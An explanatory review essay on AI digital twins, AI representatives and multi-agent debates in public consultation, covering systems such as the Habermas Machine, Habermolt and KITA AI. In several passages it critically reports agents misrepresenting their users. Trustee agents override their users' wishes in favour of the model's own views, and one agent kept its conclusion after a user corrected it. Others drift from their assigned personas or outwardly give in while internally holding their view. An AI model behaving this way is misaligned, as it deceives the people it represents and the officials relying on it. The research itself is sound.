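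The agents then discussed twelve proposals that later went to a national vote. The program gave each agent its lawmaker's actual vote on the proposal, so the agents only had to supply reasons, not predict votes. An AI mediator drafted four short statements for the party, the agents commented on and rated them, and the mediator revised the best one over five rounds.

To measure the result, Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by how they had voted. A statement's *coverage* is the share of factions whose agents give it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. With factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, a statement that reaches that average in only the two largest has a coverage of 0.5. The second column of the table gives the number of proposals on which the generated statements had clearly higher coverage than the party's press release. The third gives the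 same count using ratings based on what the lawmakers said about the proposals in parliament. The last column shows how closely the agents' ratings of the press releases matched the ratings based on speeches.

| Party | Better, by agents' ratings | Better, by speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
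| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

No lawmaker rated any of the statements, and the agents' ratings are almost bound to favour the generated ones, because the mediator revised those to please the same agents and nobody did so for the press releases. The speeches provide a fairer test. By that measure, the generated statements keep their advantage for the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Centre, but mostly lose it for the Liberals. The low correlation for the Swiss People's Party means that its agents predict its lawmakers' views poorly.

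A press release also has a different purpose, partly to show a united party. Gudiño-Rosero concedes this and adds that a statement that blends every faction's concerns may hide disagreements voters would want to see. A list of the factions and their reasons might serve an official better.

### Flattened differences

Critics of simulated respondents say that models flatten the differences within a group, so that every tenant sounds like the typical tenant, and measurements support this criticism. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 questions. The twins built on 500 answers were closer to twins built on demographics alone than to the people they were copying. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The Brazilian models also did worse for conservatives and for people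 without a college education. In 2024, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues had already warned in *LLM Voting* that AI voters could make the results of city budget votes less diverse.

When a model has little information about a person, it falls back on its own biases, which are hard to predict. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models lean left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but when nine of them voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. A model's questionnaire score did not predict how it voted. In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that an LLM recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW. A developer therefore can't correct for a model's bias by measuring it once.

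Defenders reply that flattening comes from thin descriptions, and that a long interview gives the model details specific to the person. The best evidence is a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built agents from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these agents scored 0.83 on a large American social survey, where 1 would mean that they predicted people's answers as well as people reproduced their own two weeks later. Agents that were also given survey answers scored 0.86, and agents given only demographics scored 0.74.

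That gain is larger than any in Peng and colleagues' table. They object that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how far the interviews had already covered the survey's questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also cites an analysis in which 500 of a person's own answers did no better than demographics, with accuracies of 0.757 and 0.765. Interviews may well capture reasons that questionnaires miss, but until someone repeats the interview result on policy choices with open data, an official should assume that twins understate disagreement within a group. Adding random variation would not fix this, because it would make the answers more diverse without assigning the dissent to the people who hold it.

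### Prediction and consent

Even a twin that always predicted its owner's choices correctly would not have the owner's permission to vote on their behalf. A person who would support a new tram line has not yet said so, and may want to hear from neighbours first, abstain, or change their mind in the polling booth.

Hidalgo responds to this objection by proposing that every part of the system be voluntary. People choose what data to supply and can withdraw it, pick the prediction algorithm from an open market, and correct the twin when it errs. The results are unofficial and not binding. The objection is much weaker under these conditions because the system is closer to an opinion poll than to an election. Jarrett and colleagues similarly say that their agents are for simulation and should not replace human accountability.

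It would be harder to keep these safeguards in an official system. Hidalgo wants twins because people lack the time to follow hundreds of decisions, but checking how a twin voted on them takes time too. If most users never check, their silence would count as approval. Gudiño-Rosero fears that people who trust their twins would stop learning about the issues, and that a government could use such detailed political profiles to monitor or manipulate its citizens. Agents already deliberate on behalf of users on platforms such as Habermolt, but each user there has chosen to send one.

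The Brazilian method fills in views for people who would not have chosen anything. Its main benefit is an estimate for people nobody asked, based on their age, schooling and politics. Gudiño-Rosero recommends collecting as little personal data as possible, and notes that a few demographic facts can be enough to estimate what a group wants. This protects privacy but makes each twin little more than a stereotype. Using such twins seems acceptable if officials label the group estimate as a prediction, but not if they count it as votes.

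Even someone who agrees to have an agent must decide what kind. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, distinguish a *delegate*, which votes as the person would, from a *trustee*, which votes for what it estimates to be in the person's interest. Their trustee scores the short-term and long-term benefit to the person of voting yes and of voting no, and combines them:

U = α × short-term + (1 − α) × long-term

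The trustee votes for whichever option has the higher U, and a low α puts more weight on the future. The researchers tested delegates and trustees on 100 invented American voters. On average across four models, support for increasing immigration was 59% among delegates and 92% among trustees focused on the long term. Support for limiting carbon emissions was 75% among delegates and nearly 100% among those trustees.

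Fulay and colleagues see a benefit in the second result because trustees moved towards the expert consensus on questions such as climate change and vaccination. But the models' default answers agreed with the experts on all those questions, and on immigration the trustees also moved towards the models' default. A bias towards the model's opinion could therefore explain both results. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters, whose delegates had presumably started furthest from that opinion. A real person could not detect a bad trustee by comparing its vote with her own, as she could with a delegate, because a trustee is supposed to disagree with her sometimes.

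## AI representatives that deliberate for individual people

An agent that represents someone in a discussion has to give that person's reasons, respond to other people's and decide when to give way, as well as predict how that person would vote. Researchers began with a simpler arrangement, in which people write their own arguments and an AI drafts statements they might all accept.

### The Habermas Machine

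The best-known system of this type is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five, who never met, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
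2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings to pick the most promising drafts.
3. People rank those drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person criticises the winner, and the system writes revised statements.
5. People rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the original winner.

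To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups write a rival statement, with a bonus if the group preferred it. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over trained amateurs, though the machine needed seconds and the humans several minutes. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the judges thought these statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarised the group's views.

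The groups also ended up less divided. If 80% of a group is on one side of a question and 20% on the other, its agreement score is 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but not among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators seemed to have a similar effect in the rounds they won, so the procedure may explain the change more than the AI does. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. An analysis of the texts found that their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

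MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect people trusted the machine partly because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. Other people may trust AI too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Sceptics might therefore stay out of a consultation run this way.

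In the follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) consider how to extend the method to large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a common statement for each table, combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. This is only a proposal, and the researchers warn that seeking endorsement from a large group may produce short, bland statements. They also note that the model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English. Those people would then have less say over which drafts the group saw.

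### How Habermolt works

Everyone in such a deliberation still has to write, read and return for each round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website intended to remove that burden by having agents deliberate while their users are away.

A user begins by chatting with an agent, which saves what it learns in a *memory*, a free-text document that it uses in every later deliberation. The user sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations. It joins those for which its memory seems sufficient, and then does three things:

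1. It writes a two-to-four-sentence opinion for the user. Its instructions forbid hedging and tell it to admit when the memory gives no clear position.
2. It reads everyone's opinions and can add a *candidate statement*, a proposed common position, if it finds that something important is missing.
3. It ranks all the candidate statements.

The program combines the rankings to find a winner. The process has no rounds, so when a new statement arrives, the program puts it in the middle of every existing ranking, and each agent can move it up or down later. Users can ask for an interview on a particular topic before their agent writes anything. They can edit its memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the program then recalculates the result.

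The agent can greatly influence what the user seems to think through its choice of interview questions. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a proposed ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

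### The Schulze method

Habermolt combines rankings using the *Schulze method*, which compares candidates in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three invented statements on the social media question. Statement A supports a ban, B requires parental consent, and C leaves the decision to schools.

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

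Six agents prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no statement beats both of the others.

Schulze (2019), in *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method*, breaks such circles by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. A beats B by six votes and B beats C by seven, so A has a chain to C with a strength of six. C's only chain to A is its direct win, with a strength of five, so A ranks above C despite losing to it directly. B can reach A only through C, with majorities of seven and five, so that chain has a strength of five. A's direct win over B has a strength of six, so A also ranks above B and wins.

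In general, if d(X, Y) is the number of agents who prefer X to Y, then

p(X, Y) = the largest value, over all chains from X to Y, of the smallest d in the chain

and X ranks above Y when p(X, Y) is greater than p(Y, X).

The title of Schulze's paper lists the method's main properties. "Condorcet-consistent" means that a statement that beats every other one head to head always wins. "Monotonic" means that moving a statement up in someone's ranking can't make it lose. "Clone-independent" means that near-copies of a statement don't split its support, which matters when language models write the candidates. Suppose an agent adds a reworded version of A, and A's four supporters divide evenly between the two versions. If only first choices counted, B would win with three votes to two for each version of A. Under the Schulze method, one version of A still wins. The Habermas Machine's rule is also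 clone-independent.

### Opinions that sound alike

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see how varied the opinions were, Low and colleagues converted each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between pairs from the same deliberation. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

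| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Through an agent hosted outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Agents acting alone produced noticeably more uniform opinions. In the worst case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as uniform. Opinions based on longer memories were very slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15).

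As with digital twins, the likely explanation is that the model gives its own usual answer when the memory contains little on a topic. The problem is worse in a deliberation because the agents then rank statements drawn from these opinions, so the winning statement could reflect an artificial consensus that few users share.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and Low and colleagues didn't assign interviews at random. People who ask for an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, a designer could reasonably require a short interview before an agent speaks on a topic that is new to it, though this would be less convenient.

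### Statements people accept and statements officials can use

An official needs a statement that participants recognise as theirs and that is specific enough to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, using the opinions from ten deliberations. For representativeness, an AI judge read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement fitted them better than a baseline statement, which a language model had written in a single step. For actionability, the judge gave a score from 1 to 5. A 2 means a direction without specifics, such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable". A 4 means that a civil servant could draft a regulation from the statement. The researchers used two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the results for the baseline and the three best methods:

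| Method | Representative, GPT | Representative, Claude | Actionable, GPT | Actionable, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt, Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, combined another way | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Low and colleagues conclude that making statements representative conflicts with making them usable. Habermolt's winning statements were the most representative but stayed vague, while the model told to be specific wrote the most usable ones. This is plausible because naming who must do what by when gives people something to disagree with. Low and Duys compare their own process to a popularity contest that favours bland statements.

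However, the size of the conflict depends almost entirely on which model is the judge. GPT rated the specific statements as much less representative of the agents than the baseline. Claude rated them as nearly as representative as Habermolt's own winners and about twice as actionable. Because the two judges disagree this much and there are no answers from the users, it's too early to say that an official has to choose between the two aims.

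Replacing the Schulze method made little difference, which is unsurprising because one statement often beats all the others head to head. According to CIVS, an online voting service, such a statement usually exists, and all the methods it offers then pick the same winner. The wording of the model's instructions mattered far more. Low and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having a model rewrite Habermolt's winner to be more specific. The agents would need to rank the rewritten version, since the added details are most likely to lose support.

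### Users who don't come back

Habermolt's main protection against misrepresentation is the user's ability to correct the agent. The site sends users a weekly email about the agent action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Even so, of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one.

This figure doesn't distinguish satisfied users from inattentive ones. Low and Duys blame low stakes, because nobody bothers to check an agent when the result changes nothing. But the few recorded corrections suggest that the agents made real errors. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. One user couldn't understand the opinion at all and asked for something simpler. Another objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning.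 The agent conceded the historical point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

Correcting the agent's memory changes what it does next, but opinions it has already submitted in similar deliberations stay as they were until the user finds and edits each one. A more active agent therefore leaves its user more to check. The system also can't determine whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, so Low and colleagues propose asking the user.

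### Unequal influence between agents

Even if every agent represented its user accurately, some could still get more of what their users want for reasons unrelated to the merits. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, measures this. In their system, an agent interviews a person and then joins a discussion with four other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafts a policy and revises it after every round.

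The researchers started with invented personas and an open question. They asked the agents to write rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of agents that coordinate with little human direction. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. Personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. If most of the personas wanted similar rules, the agents would have had little to disagree about.

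To force a choice, the researchers then had agents divide a budget among four priorities. For AI in education, these were equal access to AI tools, learning without AI, protection from harm, and lessons about AI. An agent's influence is the similarity between the budget its persona wanted (p) and the group's final budget (g), both in percentages:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

If a persona wants 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

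In 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions, its place in the speaking order and the model it ran on. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their persona's preferred percentages or spoke later in the round. Being more analytical had no clear effect. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Google's Gemini models and found the same pattern, with these effects:

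| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| States the persona's percentages | 2.45 |
| Asks for more than the persona wants | 2.12 |
| Speaks one place later | 0.44 |

The effect of message length is sizable compared with the benefit of being represented at all. In the Gemini experiment, a group's final budget was 75.0% similar to what each of its own personas wanted, while budgets from groups the persona had no part in were 68.8% similar. Having an agent in the group therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points. If the effect of length is steady, going from 5 to 100 words per message adds another 3.4 points, more than half the gain from having an agent.

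Some of this is easy to fix. A designer can set a common message length, rotate the speaking order and have every agent state its person's numbers. Honest numbers worked at least as well as exaggerated ones in both experiments. Cooperativeness is harder to fix, because a resident who asks her agent to be considerate will get slightly less of what she wants, and forbidding agents to compromise would defeat the purpose of the discussion. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but haven't tested this.

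If a city let people bring their own agents, as Habermolt does, those who paid for better ones could end up with more influence. Even among the Gemini models, the most capable one gained 1.3 points more than the smallest. Anyone who learned how message length and tone affect the result could also exploit those effects.

### How 746 people rated their representatives

Anthis and colleagues then tried the budget task with 746 Americans, who each went through three processes in random order, on a different topic each time:

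- In *direct discussion*, the person talked with four AI agents playing invented people, while the Policy Writer drafted the budget.
- With an *AI representative*, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion.
- With a *single AI*, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget alone.

When people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10 at the end, direct discussion averaged 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Both AI processes relied on much the same input from the person, a short interview, so the difference in their ratings seems to come from having an advocate or a visible debate. This is some support for using separate agents instead of one large model, at least in terms of what people like.

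The paper's summary reports that AI representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The scores above give a smaller figure, since 6.9 is 0.8 points above 6.1 and the whole gap is 1.5, which makes 53%. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction in three ways, and the 68% matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. This table gives the gains over the single AI in standard deviations:

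| Measure | AI representative | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison, 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

(Rounding explains the small differences from 53% and 82%.) The 68% is thus the most favourable of three possible satisfaction figures. The fairness result is more solid, because the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant. The fairness questions covered, for example, whether people had influence over the outcome and whether the process was free of bias.

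People generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One participant felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another felt their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder, leaned more toward having a representative. Some participants found direct discussion difficult because they couldn't keep up with the AI participants.

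That last complaint points to the study's biggest limitation, which is that the "direct discussion" was with AI agents. The score of 7.6 is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate a meeting with their neighbours. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had experienced the human version. Satisfaction also doesn't show that the resulting policy was any better. The questionnaire covered whether the process was "wonderful" and "pleasant to use", so flattering participants could raise its scores, and nobody assessed whether the budgets would achieve their aims.

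### Whether the person has to be present

Habermas sees deliberation as something people do together. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* describes it as a process in which participants question claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations. If only a person's AI agent receives the arguments, it's unclear whether the person has deliberated.

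Some critics make a similar objection to the Habermas Machine, even though its participants write for themselves. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus the goal. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that people who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that help a policy last once it is adopted.

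The Habermas Machine results suggest that people can learn from a deliberation without meeting anyone. Groups that used the machine moved closer together, while groups that only read one another's opinions did not. The machine's users read a draft that took account of other people's views and wrote a response to it, which Habermolt's users mostly don't do.

Anthis and colleagues report the only direct comparison. People changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an AI representative spoke for them. Some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice. The results look encouraging for representatives, but participants followed the discussion and rated it as it went along, so the study doesn't show what happens to someone who isn't watching. Low and colleagues say that Habermolt can't show this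 either. If a user's views change, the cause might be the deliberation, something they read elsewhere or the passage of time.

Because the person is absent from the deliberation, their agent must respond to good arguments without them. In Anthis and colleagues' system, an agent may change the position it argues for if strong evidence undermines its person's reasons, but it may not accept a proposal on the person's behalf or claim that the person has changed their mind. These rules are sensible but don't fully solve the problem. Suppose a tenant opposes new towers beside the station because she expects to lose her home, and her agent softens its opposition after hearing that the city will rehouse everyone nearby. The draft policy shifts towards building the towers, and the official sees a compromise. But the tenant has not heard the promise and may have good reason not to believe it.

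Low and Duys concede that much of deliberation's value lies in the process, and that people who always send an agent may lose the habit of arguing things through, but they say their agents are meant for decisions in which the person would otherwise have no part. Tessler and colleagues add that a policy usually affects far more people than can attend any meeting, so the comparison should also include those who are left out.

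This reply is convincing where the alternative is no consultation. It fails if a city uses agents to replace a meeting it would otherwise have held, and cities will be tempted to do this because agents are much cheaper. In either case, it is better to treat the output of absent people's agents as information about what those people might say than as an agreement they have reached.

Before softening its position, an agent could also send its user the strongest objection it had met and ask whether that changes anything. This would take a minute and would restore some of what the person missed. It would depend on people answering, though, and Habermolt's users rarely did. Low and Duys think they would answer if the outcome mattered to them. A council could test this by attaching a real decision to the result.

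## Debates between agents that stand for groups or values

An agent can also stand for a group, such as tenants, or for a value, such as security. An official who has such agents debate usually wants to learn what conclusions each group's concerns lead to and what each policy would sacrifice. If every agent recommends the same policy in the end, the official may learn neither.

### When agreement is a fault

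Discussion can make models more accurate when a question has a right answer. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google photographs of a jar and asked how many disks it held. Groups of three chatted until they agreed on a number. The agreed numbers had an average squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the members' first guesses. Talking also helped when the models judged which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted. It did not help groups made up of copies of one model.

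A housing policy has no correct answer of this kind, and artificial consensus is harmful in policy advice because it hides objections. Suppose a city sets up agents for tenants, builders and taxpayers, and all three recommend public housing. The taxpayers' agent presumably had concerns about the cost. If it dropped them during the debate, city officials see three endorsements and don't learn who objects to paying.

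Debating agents can lose facts as well as positions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of the evidence on a news issue and a starting position of yes or no. After three rounds in which GPT-4.1 agents read one another's statements, 68% of the facts most important to the issue had disappeared from what they wrote, compared with 19% after three rounds without reading one another. A mixed group of GPT, Gemini and Qwen agents lost 40%. Wan and colleagues accept that any discussion has to shorten things, but an official would want to know which facts were missing.

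*Meta-consensus* is a more useful aim than agreement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) takes the idea from research on citizens' assemblies. People reach meta-consensus when they share an understanding of how the relevant considerations apply to the options, even if they choose differently. The tenants' and taxpayers' agents could agree that public housing would lower rents and raise taxes, and still disagree about whether to build it.

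### Why agents end up agreeing

*Preserving Disagreement* names two suspected causes of artificial consensus. The first is that agents running on the same model share tendencies, which using different models should help counter. The second is *debate capture*, in which the other side's arguments persuade an agent to abandon its assigned view. Keeping agents apart should help prevent this.

There is good evidence that the agents share tendencies. Wan and colleagues also put each question directly to the underlying model. The agents' final majority view matched the model's own answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which agents could read one another. Chance alone would produce a match half the time, so the model's own answer influences the outcome but doesn't determine it.

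Flechtner found that agents without assigned views gave similar answers even before they talked to each other. Groups of five agents discussed twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies and filled in the assemblies' surveys before and after. Before discussion, the average distance between two agents' answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for the human participants. In groups that mixed model families, it was about 9.5. Discussion brought the humans' answers closer together but moved the agents' slightly further apart, so persuasion can't explain the agents' similarity.

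In a pilot with 60 debates, Flechtner gave the agents personas built from clusters of real participants' answers. Their starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human figure, and their rankings of the policies did not move closer during the debate. This suggests that debate does not always erase assigned differences. Wan and colleagues' agents did converge, perhaps because a yes or no is easier to give up than a detailed set of concerns. Telling those agents to be stubborn preserved much more of their disagreement but did little to preserve the facts.

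Agents can also drift from their assigned roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models strayed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. If an agent drifts back to the model's usual opinion, it may look as if another agent persuaded it.

An agent that gives in during a debate may not have changed its view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, then had three scripted agents give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. Ni and Zou then searched the model's internal activity for the unstated intermediate step, which in this example is Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented their original step more often than an unrelated one, by 22 to 85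 percentage points. These were factual questions, so the result may not carry over to values, but it is a reason not to treat an agent's final statement as proof that it was persuaded.

The rules of the debate also affect how much agents agree. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), stakeholder agents that debated a fixed list of actions for three rounds reached full consensus only 6% of the time. When a moderator instead wrote a compromise and showed it to the agents, at least two-thirds of them agreed in every debate, but they never reached full consensus because each wanted a different change. An official who hears that "two-thirds of stakeholders agreed" therefore needs to know whether the agents were responding to a fixed list or a moderator's compromise.

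### KITA AI from stakeholders to reports

KITA AI shows officials the disagreements as well as any preferred option. It has three main modules, which run in order and add to a shared transcript, according to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues. An optional module can search the web for background before the main modules run.

The *Agent Builder* turns a policy scenario into a list of stakeholder personas. Either a language model or the user specifies the relevant demographic differences, such as age or income, and a value system for each persona. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that later modules can't add a perspective missing from this list. Leaving the list to a language model is therefore risky, because any stakeholders it overlooks won't take part.

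The *Debate Engine* has the personas make proposals in philosopher Stephen Toulmin's format, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the assumption that connects the two. An objection must quote the argument it attacks. If no agent answers the objection, the system counts it as conceded. This gives officials a record of the exact points each agent disputed.

The *Report Engine* then assesses the proposals under several value systems, some based on philosophical traditions and others on indicators such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It produces a separate report on the same debate for each value system, so an official can see when a policy does well under one and badly under another.

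Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe KITA AI but give no evidence that its advice is good. They built one mode that replays past policy debates, with web searches limited to dates before the debate ended, and checks whether the system reproduces the outcome. Another mode changes the facts of a past case to see whether the proposals change, which guards against a model repeating a memorized outcome. The researchers report no results from either mode. They also don't compare the personas with real stakeholders, measure how often the personas converge, or test whether officials make better decisions with the reports.

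Reproducing past outcomes would be an odd test for this system, because a government's final decision shows which side won but not whether the system described the losing side correctly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the models' biases persist even with detailed personas, and that nobody should treat the output as a consultation with the population.

### How a proposal survives objections

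KITA AI uses an *argument graph* to work out which proposals survive. The graph has an arrow from each objection to the argument it attacks. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe their rule only loosely, but they cite Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which gives exact rules. Dung's rules depend only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. A set of arguments defends an argument A if its members attack every argument that attacks A.

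The most cautious rule first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. Dung calls the result the *grounded extension*. Here is an invented dispute about the apartment towers beside the station:

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A. Allow the towers, because the city is short of homes | – |
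| B. The towers would force current tenants out of the district | A |
| C. The city will give those tenants nearby flats at their old rent | B |
| D. There are no empty flats nearby | C |

If the debate ends after C, the rule accepts C because nothing attacks it. C attacks B, the only objection to A, so the rule also accepts A and the towers survive.

If the tenants' agent gets another turn and adds D, the result changes. Nothing attacks D, so the rule accepts it. D attacks C, the only reply to B, so the rule now accepts B again. B attacks A, so the rule rejects A and the proposal for the towers fails.

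Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." This is a weakness for policy advice, because one more turn of debate could change the verdict on the towers, and the graph doesn't show whether D is true. A good proposal can also be rejected because an agent missed an objection. A designer could at least mark any proposal that was accepted or rejected because of the final turn.

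Facts can't settle some disputes. Suppose one agent argues for the towers because people without homes need them, and another argues for keeping the old buildings because tenants should be able to stay. The two arguments attack each other, and since neither is free from attack, the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines *preferred extensions*, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. Here there are two, one containing the argument for the towers and the other containing the argument for the old buildings. An official would learn more from seeing both sets than from being told that neither argument was accepted.

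*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, by Bench-Capon, adds values to the graph. In the version described in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. If the council ranks housing the homeless above protecting current tenants, the tenants' attack fails and the argument for the towers is accepted. With the opposite ranking, the argument for keeping the old buildings is accepted. If the council ranks the two values equally, both attacks succeed and the cautious rule again accepts neither argument. Because the arguments are the same each time, the official can see that the choice between these values decides the outcome.

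### The AI Council

*Preserving Disagreement* directly tests the use of different models in a system called the AI Council. Three advocate agents each write a case for one policy option, criticise the other two options and answer criticisms of their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator has instructions to judge the options by one value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity.

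The council considered two questions. On child welfare, the options were intensive support to keep families together, placing children outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. On urban housing, they were rent control, looser building rules, and public housing paid for by new taxes. In 50 of the 120 deliberations, all the agents ran on one small model, Mistral-7B. In the other 70, each evaluator ran on a different model, and the advocates used different models too.

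The study measures agreement by *first-choice concentration*. The leading option among three always has at least a third of the first choices, so the measure subtracts that third and rescales the rest. If m of the seven evaluators put the leading option first,

concentration = (m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

Unanimity gives 100%. Seven votes can't divide evenly among three options, so the lowest possible value is 14.3%, when the leader has three votes. (The formula printed in the study rounds 7/3 down to 2, which would make that value 20%, but the study's own figures fit the version above.)

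| | One model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9%, or about 5.6 of 7 votes | 46.1%, or about 4.5 votes |
| Housing | 46.0%, or about 4.5 votes | 22.9%, or about 3.4 votes |

Mixing models therefore moved about one vote away from the leading option in each scenario. In housing, this changed the advice. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing won 12, looser building rules won three, and five were ties.

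On child welfare, intensive support won all 25 deliberations that used one model and 32 of the 35 that used several. Intensive support offers every family more help than standard practice does, so this agreement may be reasonable, and a low concentration of results isn't always better.

The drop is large in both scenarios, but the only single-model comparison is with Mistral-7B. Another model might have divided its votes more evenly by itself. The study also didn't test whether a leading model could describe all seven viewpoints well in a single answer.

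### Faithful reasoning against diversity

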